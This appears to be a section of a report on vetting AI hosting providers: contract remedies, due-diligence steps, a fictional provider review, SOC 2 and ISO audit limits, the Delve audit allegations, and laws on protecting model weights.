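In the Kettleby example, the loss is $1 billion, the cap is $44 million and there is $70 million in the bank. If the developer has a 50% chance of discovering the theft and then a 40% chance of proving where it happened (both probabilities are invented), its expected recovery is $8.8 million, less than 1% of its loss.

By the same calculation, the contract gives the host only a weak incentive to be careful. If the chance of a leak is 2% a year, the clause costs Kettleby an expected $176,000 a year, probably less than one good security engineer. Fear of losing customers is likely a stronger motive. A developer with several hosts could raise *a* by giving each a slightly different copy of the model, so that a leaked file could be traced to its source, though this helps only if the file is found.

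Rights that the customer can use before a loss are therefore worth more than damages afterwards. An audit that finds 31 people with access to the key vault, followed by a deadline to cut that number, could prevent a loss larger than any liability cap.

The protections a customer can negotiate depend on its bargaining power. Google got SpaceX to agree to a remedy for late delivery, but Anthropic, one of the biggest buyers of computing in the world, still accepted a $110 billion minimum in its contract with Amazon. A startup spending $5,000 a month will usually have to take the published terms or go elsewhere.

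If a host is willing to negotiate, a smaller customer should focus on clauses that a careful host can easily meet. The host will resist higher liability caps and larger service credits because they cost it money. But if it already keeps proper records, it needs little effort to name its subcontractors, report suspected breaches within a day and hand over key logs after deletion. If it refuses these too, the customer has some reason to doubt that the records exist.

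## Due diligence before handing over weights or workloads

*Operational due diligence* means checking how another company runs its operations, before signing with it and for as long as the relationship lasts. The check before signing is the most valuable, because a customer that hasn't moved anything yet can still walk away at no cost. US bank regulators describe the work as a cycle in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, running from planning to the end of the contract. For model weights or a customer's workload, the steps could be:

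1. The reviewer writes down what the customer would lose if the files leaked, the answers went wrong, the service stopped or the host kept the money.
2. The reviewer maps every company, person and program that could cause one of those losses.
3. The host receives a list of requested evidence, cut down to what the map shows to matter.
4. The reviewer compares the host's evidence with records that the host doesn't control.
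5. The reviewer visits the site and talks to the people who do the work.
6. The reviewer tests the controls that matter most, using harmless files and trial accounts.
7. The customer signs, signs with conditions or refuses, and records the reason.
8. The reviewer repeats the relevant steps when something on an agreed list happens, such as a breach, a new subcontractor, a change of owner, a move to another building or a more dangerous model.

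Many buyers start at step 3 by sending every provider the same questionnaire. As a result, a company that runs an open-weight model on public data asks about risks it doesn't have, and a developer with a secret model may never ask what happens to old disks.

US banking regulators have a similar complaint about their own 2023 guidance. In September 2026 they proposed replacing it, partly because it had become a checklist, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Comments are open until 16 December. Under the proposal, a supplier needs closer scrutiny only if a failure could do serious harm and is also reasonably likely. That rule suits a bank with thousands of suppliers but works poorly for weights. A 2% yearly chance of theft can look too small to matter, and the rule requires estimating that chance before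 doing the review that would reveal it. A developer should base the depth of its review only on the size of the potential loss.

A deep review takes time. Brown and colleagues studied hedge-fund reports from a firm that needed four to eight weeks for each one. Visits can be much too short. Opalesque reports that in 2004 Patric Wisard's firm sent two experts to a fund for a full working day, while managers told him that the usual review took one or two hours. At one fund with $1 billion and 22 staff, Wisard found that each principal could act alone to move money out of every prime-broker account.

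### Ranking the evidence

Suppose a host claims it can move a customer's work to a second site within four hours. Evidence for this claim can come in four grades, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|
| The host's own statement | Somebody at the host believes it, or wants the customer to |
| The host's documents | A plan exists; a dated record of a past move is better, because it lists what happened |
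| An outside report | An independent person checked the control, for the systems and dates in the report |
| A test the reviewer runs | The move works for this workload on this day |

Within the second grade, records that staff made for their own use are better evidence than papers written for customers. A ticket in which an engineer complains that the second site ran out of memory is good evidence that somebody tried using it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), written for auditors of clouds that host AI, similarly tells them to request disaster-recovery test records as well as procedures, and to compare written processes with tickets and staff interviews.

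The reviewer should choose the samples. If a host says it closes the accounts of people who leave, the reviewer can pick names at random from the payroll's list of leavers and look for their accounts. If one leaver in ten still has an account, a sample of ten will include at least one such person 65% of the time, and a sample of 29 will 95% of the time.

A test is the strongest evidence that a control works at all, but it covers one moment, while an outside report can cover a year. A careful reviewer wants both for anything whose loss would do serious harm. Similarly, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which fills in details of DORA's rules for EU financial firms, lists five kinds of evidence, from the firm's own audits to certificates, and doesn't let a firm rely over time on certificates and the provider's audit reports alone.

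### Checking statements against outside records

Hedge-fund reviewers rarely take a manager's word, because managers often give incomplete or inaccurate answers. In the reports that Brown and colleagues studied, about 9% of managers denied any past legal or regulatory trouble but turned out to have had some. Another 6% disclosed only part of their past trouble, and 23% disclosed all of it. So about two in five of the managers with something to disclose gave an incomplete answer. In conversation, 20% of managers gave figures or facts that conflicted with their own documents.

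A reviewer can also check a host's statements against outside sources. Public registers show which company holds an internet address, and public logs list the security certificates issued for a company's web addresses, often including those of its test machines. In the United States, lenders usually register their claims on a borrower's equipment, so a reviewer can find out who would have first claim on the chips if the host went bankrupt. Some states publish breach notices. Former customers can say how long it took to get their files back.

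Outsiders don't always cooperate with due diligence. Most auditors, especially the largest firms, would not discuss their work with the hedge-fund investigators, and some would not confirm that a fund was their client even when the fund had given permission.

### Questions that separate a sound host from a weak one

Good questions require a name, a date or a file as an answer, because a well-run host can find these quickly and a badly run one can't easily invent them. The table lists two such questions for each of the five kinds of risk.

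| Area | Question | Evidence that would settle it | Answer that should stop the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Who can decrypt our files today? | The key service's log, matched to the payroll | The host can't produce names, or people share a login |
| Custody | Where is every copy, including converted ones? | A search of storage for large files, with the reviewer watching | The search finds a copy that nobody can explain |
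| Suppliers | Which outside companies can reach our data, including in testing? | The host's bills and network addresses, compared with its list | A company with access is missing from the list |
| Suppliers | How soon must each of them tell you about a suspected breach? | The signed contract | They have no duty to tell the host |
| Running the model | Which weights, number format and chat template will you use? | Fingerprints that the developer confirms, and a log of changes | The host won't say, or reserves the right to change them silently |
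| Running the model | May we compare your answers with a trusted copy at any time? | The customer's own prompts, sent without warning | The terms forbid it |
| Continuity | When did you last move live work to the second site, and what broke? | A dated record that lists the faults | Never, and the host won't try before signing |
| Continuity | How would we leave if you closed next month? | A trial export that runs on another host | Only the host's own software can read the files |
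| Payment | What is the most we could have paid for and not received? | The payment schedule beside the delivery schedule | Full prepayment to a host whose lenders have first claim on the chips |
| Payment | Can we set a spending limit that cuts off a stolen key? | A limit of $10 on a trial account, which the reviewer then tries to exceed | The host offers only alerts |

These stops assume that the customer could suffer a loss in each area. A company running a public model on public data can ignore the custody rows, and the first payment row matters little to a company that pays monthly after delivery. The words "what broke" are deliberate, because a host that reports a flawless failover test has probably run an easy one.

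A provider's refusal to answer questions can be reason enough to reject it. *Operational due diligence*, published by portfolio institutional, quotes a hedge-fund reviewer who turned down a fund at once because it would let investors approach its directors only in writing, through lawyers. But a large cloud that gives every customer the same standard refusal is protecting its staff's time, so a reviewer can infer little from it. A small host that answers other customers but refuses this one is more worrying. When a refusal isn't disqualifying on its own, the US bank guidance suggests recording the gap, finding other information, adding controls or choosing another supplier.

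### The reviewer's veto

At firms that invest in hedge funds, the team that likes a fund's returns often disagrees with the team that checks its back office. According to AIMA, the hedge-fund industry's trade association, many investors let the operational reviewers block an investment even when the financial case is good. The same conflict arises at an AI developer when the team that needs chips finds a site that the security team doesn't trust.

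SBAI, a standards body for hedge funds and similar investments, surveyed 44 institutional investors for its *Operational Due Diligence Practices Survey* (2024). Among those with a dedicated review team, 32% gave it a formal veto, 15% described an "effective" one, and 38% gave none. Most teams with a veto used it once a year at most. SBAI thinks this may mean that people settle problems earlier. Reviewers may also be giving in, since just under a quarter of all respondents had felt pressure to approve an investment despite the risks they had found. One in seven declined to answer that question. About 41% did not always have enough time for a review.

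In a 2019 JP Morgan survey of 227 investors, a third said they had turned down a manager who failed the operational review, according to Hedgeweek's *Operational due diligence considerations*.

A reviewer with an unrestricted veto will refuse too many hosts, because every site has faults and reviewers get blamed for a leak but not for a model that came out three months late. Hedge-fund reviewers rarely veto over a single fault and more often do so when a manager fails several checks. A workable compromise is to agree which faults justify a veto before anyone has picked a favourite host. Any other fault becomes a condition of the deal or a reason to pay less. The chief executive may overrule a veto, but only in writing and with the reviewer's reasons attached. The reviewer should also report to somebody other than the person who wants the deal, as 80% of the dedicated teams in the SBAI survey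 did.

### One review from request to decision

Penhallow Inference is a fictional provider. The insurer with the claims assistant has fine-tuned an open-weight model on 400,000 old claims files and wants Penhallow to run it for $60,000 a month, $20,000 less than the next-lowest offer.

In the first week, the reviewer estimates that a leak of the files would cost $12 million, or $30 a file, and that an outage would cost $50,000 a day. The reviewer also treats the weights as sensitive, because a model can sometimes repeat text from its training data. The insurer agrees on which findings would stop the handover, including any company with access to claims data that the provider hasn't listed.

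Penhallow's evidence arrives in week two and looks excellent. It includes a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report, a current security certificate, a failover plan with a promised recovery time of four hours, and a list of two subcontractors. The insurer's claims department wants to sign.

In week three the reviewer searches the public certificate logs and finds several Penhallow test machines at addresses that belong to a small cloud company. That company isn't on the list, and the SOC 2 report covers only the systems that serve customers. Penhallow's sales engineer says the machines are for development and hold only made-up data.

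The reviewer had prepared for an answer like this by sending 500 invented claims through a trial account, using surnames that no real customer has. During the visit in week four, the reviewer asks a developer to search the test machines for those surnames. The search finds 212 of the claims in a debugging file. A script copies that file from the live service every night, and no one in sales, including the sales engineer, knew about it.

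The failover is the other surprise. Managers have approved the plan every year, but there is no record of a test, and the head of operations admits that nobody has run it for fear of interrupting customers. Penhallow agrees to move just the insurer's trial account. The second site starts answering after 50 minutes, well within the promised time, but it is running the original open model because nobody had copied the insurer's fine-tuned file there. Its replies are fluent, but on 200 old claims with known outcomes it gets 71% right, against 94% at the main site. An uptime monitor would have recorded the failover as a success.

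The claims department points out that Penhallow would save $240,000 a year. Against a $12 million loss, that saving is worthwhile only if Penhallow adds less than two percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak, and nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. The reviewer vetoes the deal because of the missing subcontractor. The small cloud company may be careful, but Penhallow didn't know where its customers' data went, so its other answers about custody are less reliable too. The failover fault would only have led to a condition on the deal, because the insurer has a tested backup elsewhere.

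The reviewer lists the conditions for reopening the deal. Penhallow must add the cloud company to its list, require it to report suspected breaches, and stop the nightly copying. After 30 days, the reviewer will send new invented claims and search again, and Penhallow will repeat the failover with the insurer's own file in place. Meanwhile, the insurer sends Penhallow only its checks of policy wording, which contain no personal data, to run on the unmodified open model, and pays after each month.

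Hedge-fund investors are often less forgiving. In a 2014 Deutsche Bank survey, 65% said they would not consider a fund they had once vetoed, according to Hedgeweek's *Investor ODD key considerations*. Such a refusal makes sense when a manager has been dishonest, but Penhallow's faults came from carelessness, and it can fix them.

### Hosts that will not answer

Penhallow cooperated because $720,000 a year mattered to it. AWS would not search its test machines for a customer of that size. *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, and three others, says that even banks often lack the bargaining power to get information or audit rights from the dominant cloud and AI companies. The groups want regulators to stop criticising banks for failing to obtain information that isn't commercially available. That would be fairer to the banks, but it would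 not give them any more information about their suppliers.

In a *pooled review*, customers of one provider audit it together and share the cost and the findings. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, an association of European financial firms, had 39 members when it audited Google Cloud remotely in 2020, according to Urbas (2021) of Google Cloud. Its 2024 audit of AWS ran from February to December, with all the fieldwork on site at one location in Europe and one in North America. German insurers have a similar arrangement. Their second joint audit of AWS included 36 companies with over 63% of the German market by premiums, a group too large for a cloud provider to refuse lightly.

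Pooling has limits that matter for AI. The 2024 audit covered selected services, and AWS's announcement doesn't specify whether any of them run models. AWS published praise from the group's coordinators but no findings, so outsiders learn only that an audit took place. Evidence gathered in the early months could be most of a year old by the end of the audit. A pooled audit also checks what its members have in common, so the insurer would still have to test its own settings and model. European financial firms have a legal right to audit their providers, and nobody seems to have organised a comparable pool for customers of inference providers, who include many startups with no auditors or regulator to support them.

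A small customer can still take steps that don't require the provider's permission, such as searching outside records, comparing the hosted model's outputs with those of a trusted copy, setting a spending limit, testing an export and keeping its most sensitive files elsewhere.

### Well-written answers

A questionnaire mostly tests whether the host can write good answers, and software now does much of that writing. DiligenceVault's *2025 Global Manager Survey Insights* (2026) describes AI that instantly assembles replies to investors' custom questions from a firm's past answers. DiligenceVault sells such software, so it has reason to praise it. One manager it quotes said investors had asked whether the firm had an AI policy, but none had asked about AI-generated answers.

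A shared questionnaire at least lets the host answer once, in a form customers can compare. AIMA introduced a standard one for hedge funds in 1997, yet 59% of the investors in the SBAI survey still used their own. In November 2026, US trade groups for community banks and financial technology firms founded the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council (T-PASC). A supplier would undergo one assessment that many banks could use, and repeat it after a material change in its business, according to National Law Review's *T-PASC Launches to Develop Common Standards for Bank Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and two of its three founders represent the kind of company it will assess. The federal deposit insurer and state regulators support it as observers but say an assessment won't replace a bank's own review, according to National Law Review's *FDIC and State Banking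 Regulators Announce Support for T-PASC Initiative* (2026).

Sharing a form also spreads its mistakes. If it leaves out development machines, every customer that relies on it misses them. The form is most useful for collecting routine facts, which leaves the reviewer more time for tests that a provider can't pass with well-written answers alone.

### After the review

Penhallow could hire a new subcontractor the day after passing the checks. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors argue that technology now changes too fast for one-time checks to be enough, and they want banks to monitor suppliers continuously and have "circuit breakers" that contain the damage when one fails. A customer can automate some of this monitoring with a program that sends test prompts every hour, compares the host's bill with the customer's own log every night, and raises an alarm when a new address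 appears in the certificate logs or a new name appears on the subcontractor list. Each alarm needs an owner who is allowed to act on it, for example by withdrawing a key without calling a meeting.

Monitoring from outside detects only problems that are visible outside the host. Fireworks says the intrusions of October 2026 did not affect its inference service, so its customers' speed and accuracy tests would have found nothing wrong while someone copied their files. Only the host's internal records, such as the key service's log, could have revealed the copying, and customers can see those only if they hold the keys themselves or have a contract that entitles them to the records. Live monitoring therefore works best for detecting model faults and billing errors, and customers still have to repeat their checks of custody and suppliers.

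## What audits and certificates prove

Most customers get an accountant's report or a certificate and will never search a host's test machines or read its key logs themselves. They have to decide how much of their own checking the document can replace, which depends largely on choices the host made before the audit.

### From scope to opinion

SOC 2, the usual report for cloud services in the United States, follows rules set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The host's managers describe a system in writing and sign a statement that its controls meet the AICPA's criteria. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system does its work completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the host chooses which of the others to include. An outside accounting firm then tests the controls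 and gives an opinion.

Suppose Kettleby Compute, the fictional GPU cloud, now requires two people to approve every release of a decryption key. The auditor would go through roughly these steps:

1. Confirm that the description covers the key service and the halls that serve customers.
2. Match the control to a criterion, here that only authorised people can reach protected information.
3. Obtain the list of key releases in the period, say 5,000, and check that it is complete.
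4. Pick 25 at random and look for approvals from two different people.
5. Record each exception and find out what caused it.
6. Decide whether the exceptions mean that Kettleby failed the criterion. If so, the auditor gives a *qualified* opinion, which accepts the managers' statement except on that point.

A report can list several exceptions and still carry a clean opinion, so a reader who stops at the opinion will miss them.

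The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence but not certainty. By the sampling formula used earlier for output tests, a sample of 25 with no failures gives 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 11%, so more than 500 of Kettleby's 5,000 releases could still have lacked a second approval. Sampling is much worse at finding a single bad event. If one of the 5,000 releases was a theft, a sample of 25 has a 0.5% chance of including it. For model weights, the auditor would do better to use a program to check all 5,000 records.

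### Reading a SOC 2 report

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly between three months and a year. The table shows what a developer might find in Kettleby's report.

| Where to look | Entry in Kettleby's report (invented) | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Type and period | Type 2, January to June 2026 | Nobody has tested anything since June |
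| Categories | Security and availability | Nobody tested processing integrity |
| System boundary | The halls that serve customers | Development machines are outside |
| Subcontractors | The landlord, carved out | The landlord's guards and door locks are untested |
| Customer's controls | Customers remove their own leavers' accounts | If the developer forgets, Kettleby's control doesn't work |
| Exceptions | 2 of 25 leavers kept their access for over a week | Former staff may still be able to log in |

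Under the *carve-out method*, the report names the services a subcontractor provides, but the auditor doesn't test the subcontractor's controls. Under the less common *inclusive method*, the auditor tests both companies' controls. A customer who gets a carve-out report also needs the subcontractor's own report, which may exclude the controls of another subcontractor. Hosts often cover the time since the last audit period with a letter from management stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has checked that claim.

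The auditor's opinion assumes that customers carry out their own controls, formally called *complementary user entity controls*. These are easy to skip over because they read like boilerplate.

According to Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the provider defines the audit's boundary and selects the auditor, so it has an incentive to leave out its weakest processes and choose an audit period that avoids months it knows were bad. A provider could exclude machines like those behind Fireworks' second intrusion by drawing the boundary around its live service or by carving out the cloud company that hosts them.

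The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It has also proposed new rules for how a provider must describe its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the revised criteria to cover newer technologies such as AI. The incentives will remain unless the AICPA also stops providers from choosing their own audit boundary and auditor.

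### ISO certificates, FedRAMP and the AI Controls Matrix

| Scheme | What the assessor checks | What an ordinary customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Controls the host chose, against the AICPA's criteria, over a period | The tests and exceptions, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company manages security risks systematically | A certificate and a statement of scope |
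| ISO 42001 | Whether the company manages its development or use of AI systematically | A certificate and a statement of scope |
| FedRAMP | Controls the US government chose for cloud services it buys | The service's listing; federal agencies see the evidence |
| AI Controls Matrix | A published list of cloud and AI controls, with test steps | The tests themselves, but no result unless somebody runs them |

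A host could earn both ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates and still run a model with the wrong chat template. An ISO 27001 auditor asks whether the company has identified its risks, chosen controls for them, and checks and corrects its own work. The certificate doesn't list what the auditor sampled or found. ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI, including who is responsible for a system and how the company assesses its effects on people.

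FedRAMP gives the host the least choice over what counts as a control. In March 2026 it proposed standard rules for sharing vulnerabilities and assessment results with every agency that uses a service (Smith, 2026, *FedRAMP Seeks Input on Updated Continuous Monitoring Requirements*). In April it proposed replacing its single one-hour deadline for reporting incidents with deadlines that depend on severity and type of service, the strictest being 15 minutes (Mondaq, 2026, *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment On Overhaul To Incident Communications Procedures*). But the 15 minutes would start only when the provider finishes evaluating the incident, the same weak trigger that slows notices under many private contracts. The duty would also cover only incidents that threaten the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, so it probably wouldn't cover a commercial developer's weights.

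The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix and guidelines for auditors who use it. The guidelines are public and have separate versions for cloud providers and for companies that train models, so a customer can compare a host's audit with them line by line. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports as evidence for the control on independent assessments, and reports of this kind also count towards a control on compliance with laws and contracts. For independent assessments, the auditor must also confirm that the reports cover the machines used for training and deployment.

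### One control from start to finish

Control AIS-04 of the matrix requires a secure process for developing software. In the version for model providers, the auditor first interviews the people who build the models, then reads the written policies and checks who approved them and when.

In the next and most revealing step, the auditor compares a list of every model developed or changed during the period with the logs of training jobs and the systems that put models into service. Suppose the list has 40 models but the training logs show 46. The other six may be abandoned experiments, or someone may have fine-tuned a secret model and stored it where nobody is watching. A sample drawn only from the list would have missed all six.

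The auditor then picks models from the corrected list and asks for proof, such as threat models, code samples and repair tickets, that each one went through the required tests before release. Finally, the auditor verifies that the developer signs its weights, tracks versions and validates the files before deploying them. A digital signature lets the serving software detect any change to a file, so an auditor could test this control by altering one number in a copy of the weights and trying to load it on a test machine.

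Signing model weights protects against tampering but not copying, since a stolen copy has a valid signature too. The developer's signature also stops matching if the host changes the file, for example by rounding the weights to 8 bits, and someone then has to sign the new file. In the cloud-provider version of the Cloud Security Alliance's controls matrix, AIS-04 covers threat modelling, code and secret keys but has no step on signing weights, though the matrix has a separate group of controls for model security. A developer whose model runs on a cloud should ask whether its own auditor or the cloud provider's tests the converted file.

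### What a clean report leaves out

These schemes largely don't check whether a model's answers are correct. A host could include processing integrity in its SOC 2 report, but it would still choose the controls, and a control such as "we monitor errors" would miss fluent but wrong answers. The matrix comes closer in AIS-10, which covers output validation and mentions "failure patterns". But its test steps for cloud providers concentrate on harmful content, attacks hidden in outputs, and agents that do too much. An auditor could complete every step without comparing a single answer with one from a trusted copy of the model. Customers need the output tests described earlier to make that comparison.

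Theft ordered by the host's own managers is harder to rule out. The managers write the system description, choose the controls, hire the auditor and supply the records. A two-person rule fails if both people answer to the executive who wants the weights, and staff can make an unofficial copy without recording it in the ticket system. Auditors call this problem *management override* and accept that no ordinary audit can eliminate it. So a clean SOC 2 report can't settle the dispute over whether Claude's weights are safe from executives at the cloud providers that hold them. Records that the executives can't edit, such as a key log on the developer's own systems, would be better evidence than another certificate.

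### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that the auditor did the tests. Delve, a startup valued at $300 million according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, sells compliance software that gathers a company's evidence and passes it to an auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of helping hundreds of companies get audit reports without real audits.

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, claims to work for a former or current Delve client and to have compared notes with others. The main allegations are that:

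- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence;
- more than 99% of clients in the previous six months went through two audit firms, which signed whatever they received;
- the software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, along with invented security incidents;
- a client could publish a page listing its security measures before doing any of the work.

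The evidence came partly from a spreadsheet that leaked in late 2025 and contained links to draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, counts 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 259 of them apparently Type 2. DeepDelver also describes negotiating the price of a SOC 2 package down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included, so the test cost at most $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company was partly at fault too, because it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate when it had no time to rewrite them.

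In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied the allegations. It said that it doesn't issue reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign them, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It also said that similar wording is normal where companies follow a common standard, and that the prepared minutes were only templates. These are fair points about templates, but by Delve's own account, a draft report exists before the auditors run their tests. At that stage, a draft could legitimately describe the system, but it could not honestly include test results.

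About two weeks later the chief executive, Kaushik, took a different tone in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown too fast and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, halting any automation that touched audit work, and offering free repeat audits. Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought the product under false pretences, and called some of the claims fabricated. The attack, if it happened, doesn't show that the leaked documents were false. Kaushik also describes the spreadsheet as Delve's own.

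Delve's audit records leaked, and the company found some of its auditors inadequate. It hasn't been established that auditors signed reports without testing, and no court or regulator seems to have published a finding. The AICPA has said it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor and will act against members who broke its standards.

### Which AI suppliers relied on Delve

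The clearest case is LiteLLM, a gateway program whose website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the work, according to TechInformed. On 24 March, days after the allegations, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM built to steal passwords and cloud keys. They were available for about 40 minutes. At the end of the month, people were downloading the package about 3.5 million times a day.

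An honest audit might not have prevented the attack, even though the timing makes the two events look connected. LiteLLM traced the attack to a tampered security scanner in its release system, and said that permanent release credentials and an unpinned version of the scanner had worsened the damage. A careful auditor might have noticed the credentials, but only if LiteLLM had included its release system in the audit's scope. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would get certified again with another software vendor and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

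Accounts of Delve's other customers conflict. DeepDelver names Lovable, a tool for building apps with AI, as a client, and Inc. lists Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x as moving to rivals. But according to Infinity Compliance, Lovable has said it is not a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left. None of these companies is a frontier developer or a large cloud provider. Customers of frontier developers and large clouds would face the risk through a smaller supplier, such as a gateway that holds their keys.

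### What a lenient auditor's report is worth

How much a clean report should reassure a buyer depends on how often a badly run host would get one too. Let p be the share of hosts with sound controls, s the chance that a sound host gets a clean report, and u the chance that an unsound one does. The chance that a host with a clean report is sound is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)u)

Suppose 70% of hosts are sound and 95% of those get clean reports. If an auditor passes only 20% of unsound hosts, a clean report raises the buyer's confidence that a host is sound from 70% to 92%. If the auditor passes 80% of them, that confidence rises only to 73%. DeepDelver says Delve's staff boasted that no client had ever failed an audit. A high pass rate can be legitimate, because good software finds faults in time for the client to fix them. But where unsound companies pass as often as sound ones, a clean report gives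 the buyer no information about whether a company is sound.

The profession's main check on auditors is *peer review*, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. Enrolled firms go through it every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The AICPA was warning about audit software before the Delve case. MNCPA's *2024 Spring PR Prompts* (2024), from Minnesota's accountants' society, repeats a concern that auditors may over-rely on the output of such tools.

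The AICPA has since become stricter. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance that tells reviewers who see warning signs to compare several SOC 2 reports, often about five, from different partners at the firm rather than rely on a single file. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work probably doesn't meet professional standards. Zeltser, in an undated piece, knew of no firm that had been disciplined for a lax examination.

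A buyer can use the reviewers' method and compare the reports of two suppliers with the same auditor, which the suppliers will often provide under a confidentiality agreement. If the reports for a chatbot startup and a GPU cloud list the same tests and sample sizes, the auditor may not have tailored its work to each company. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, recommends suspicion when dozens of companies all report zero incidents.

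### Auditing frontier developers

A developer's security also affects people who never buy anything from it, so outsiders have proposed audits that go beyond certificates. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, want developers to set up internal audit teams, as banks and listed companies already do. These teams check the company's own controls and report to the board, so the managers they check can't keep the findings from it.

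Audits can cover a model's behaviour, the systems around it, or the company's governance. Protection of weights falls under systems, and controls on a model's behaviour do nothing to stop theft. Audits of a model go out of date fastest. By one estimate, a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would be about three releases behind by the time of the next audit. Systems and governance change more slowly and need less frequent checks.

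The audit team could consist of employees, an outside firm, or an internal head of audit working with outside specialists. Using employees exposes fewer secrets to outsiders, but employees may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the mixed form because the internal head can decide what each specialist sees. The mixed form seems the best fit for audits involving model weights, but an internal team can inspect a host only if the developer's contract with the host gives it audit rights.

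In January 2026 AVERI, a research institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of outside audit, with auditors given more access at each level. The levels range from a time-limited review to continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Nearly all SOC 2 work would fall near the bottom of this scale because its auditors assume that managers are broadly honest.

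Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal in June, aimed mainly at the US government. Under it, each large developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", where companies choose whichever evaluator asks the least of them. It suggests having the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. SOC 2 has the same weakness, and random assignment would fix it too, though hosts would probably resist losing their choice of auditor.

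Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would mainly assess the danger from models. For security, the proposal relies on the developer's own programme and penetration tests, with details going to a government agency. Outsiders would therefore check the developer's claims about bioweapons risk more directly than its claims about security.

### Whether the laws reach the host

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by internal or external parties, so the requirement applies regardless of who counts as an insider. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) confirms that the company's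 framework covers the protection of weights. However, the law doesn't set a minimum level of security.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to apply from 2027. It largely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights.

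| Rule | Duty concerning weights | Does it bind a host? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a description of the protections | Only as a developer of its own frontier models |
| RAISE Act | Broadly the same | Only as a developer of its own frontier models |
| EU Code of Practice | Name the attackers; register the locations; apply protections | Indirectly, because the developer has to register the host's machines |
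| Anthropic's proposal | Secure the whole environment, including inference and partners' access | Possibly, through a clause on third parties with privileged access |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all train models and rent out machines, but a framework that Google writes for Gemini doesn't oblige it to protect Claude. A specialist GPU cloud that trains no models has no direct duty under any of these rules.

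A clause in Anthropic's proposal comes closest to covering a host. It would require third parties whose privileged access to covered models could be misused to have security that matches the damage they could do. Anthropic's example is access to versions with weakened safeguards. A host that can read the weights can run the model without any safeguards outside the model, so the reasoning applies to such a host at least as strongly. Anthropic doesn't state whether it meant to include hosts.

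The laws are also weak on theft that nobody can yet link to harm. Under SB 53, the theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Anthropic's proposal drops that condition and would require a report within 15 days of discovery. That seems clearly better, because the government could warn people or prepare defences before anyone uses the stolen weights.

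### Secrecy against verification

Developers and hosts have a reasonable case for secrecy. A published floor plan or list of key holders would help a thief, and each outside auditor is another person whom an attacker could bribe or hack. Gomez and colleagues accept that auditors with more technical access give better assurance but create more risk. They suggest time-limited access and controlled rooms for reading sensitive material.

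Auditing how a host protects model weights is less of a security risk than it may seem. The auditor needs access records, key logs and a chance to test the limit on outbound data with a dummy file, but never the weights themselves. If the auditor's notes leak, the host can change its locks and procedures. Some checks, such as attestation, give the developer evidence without revealing anything about how the host works.

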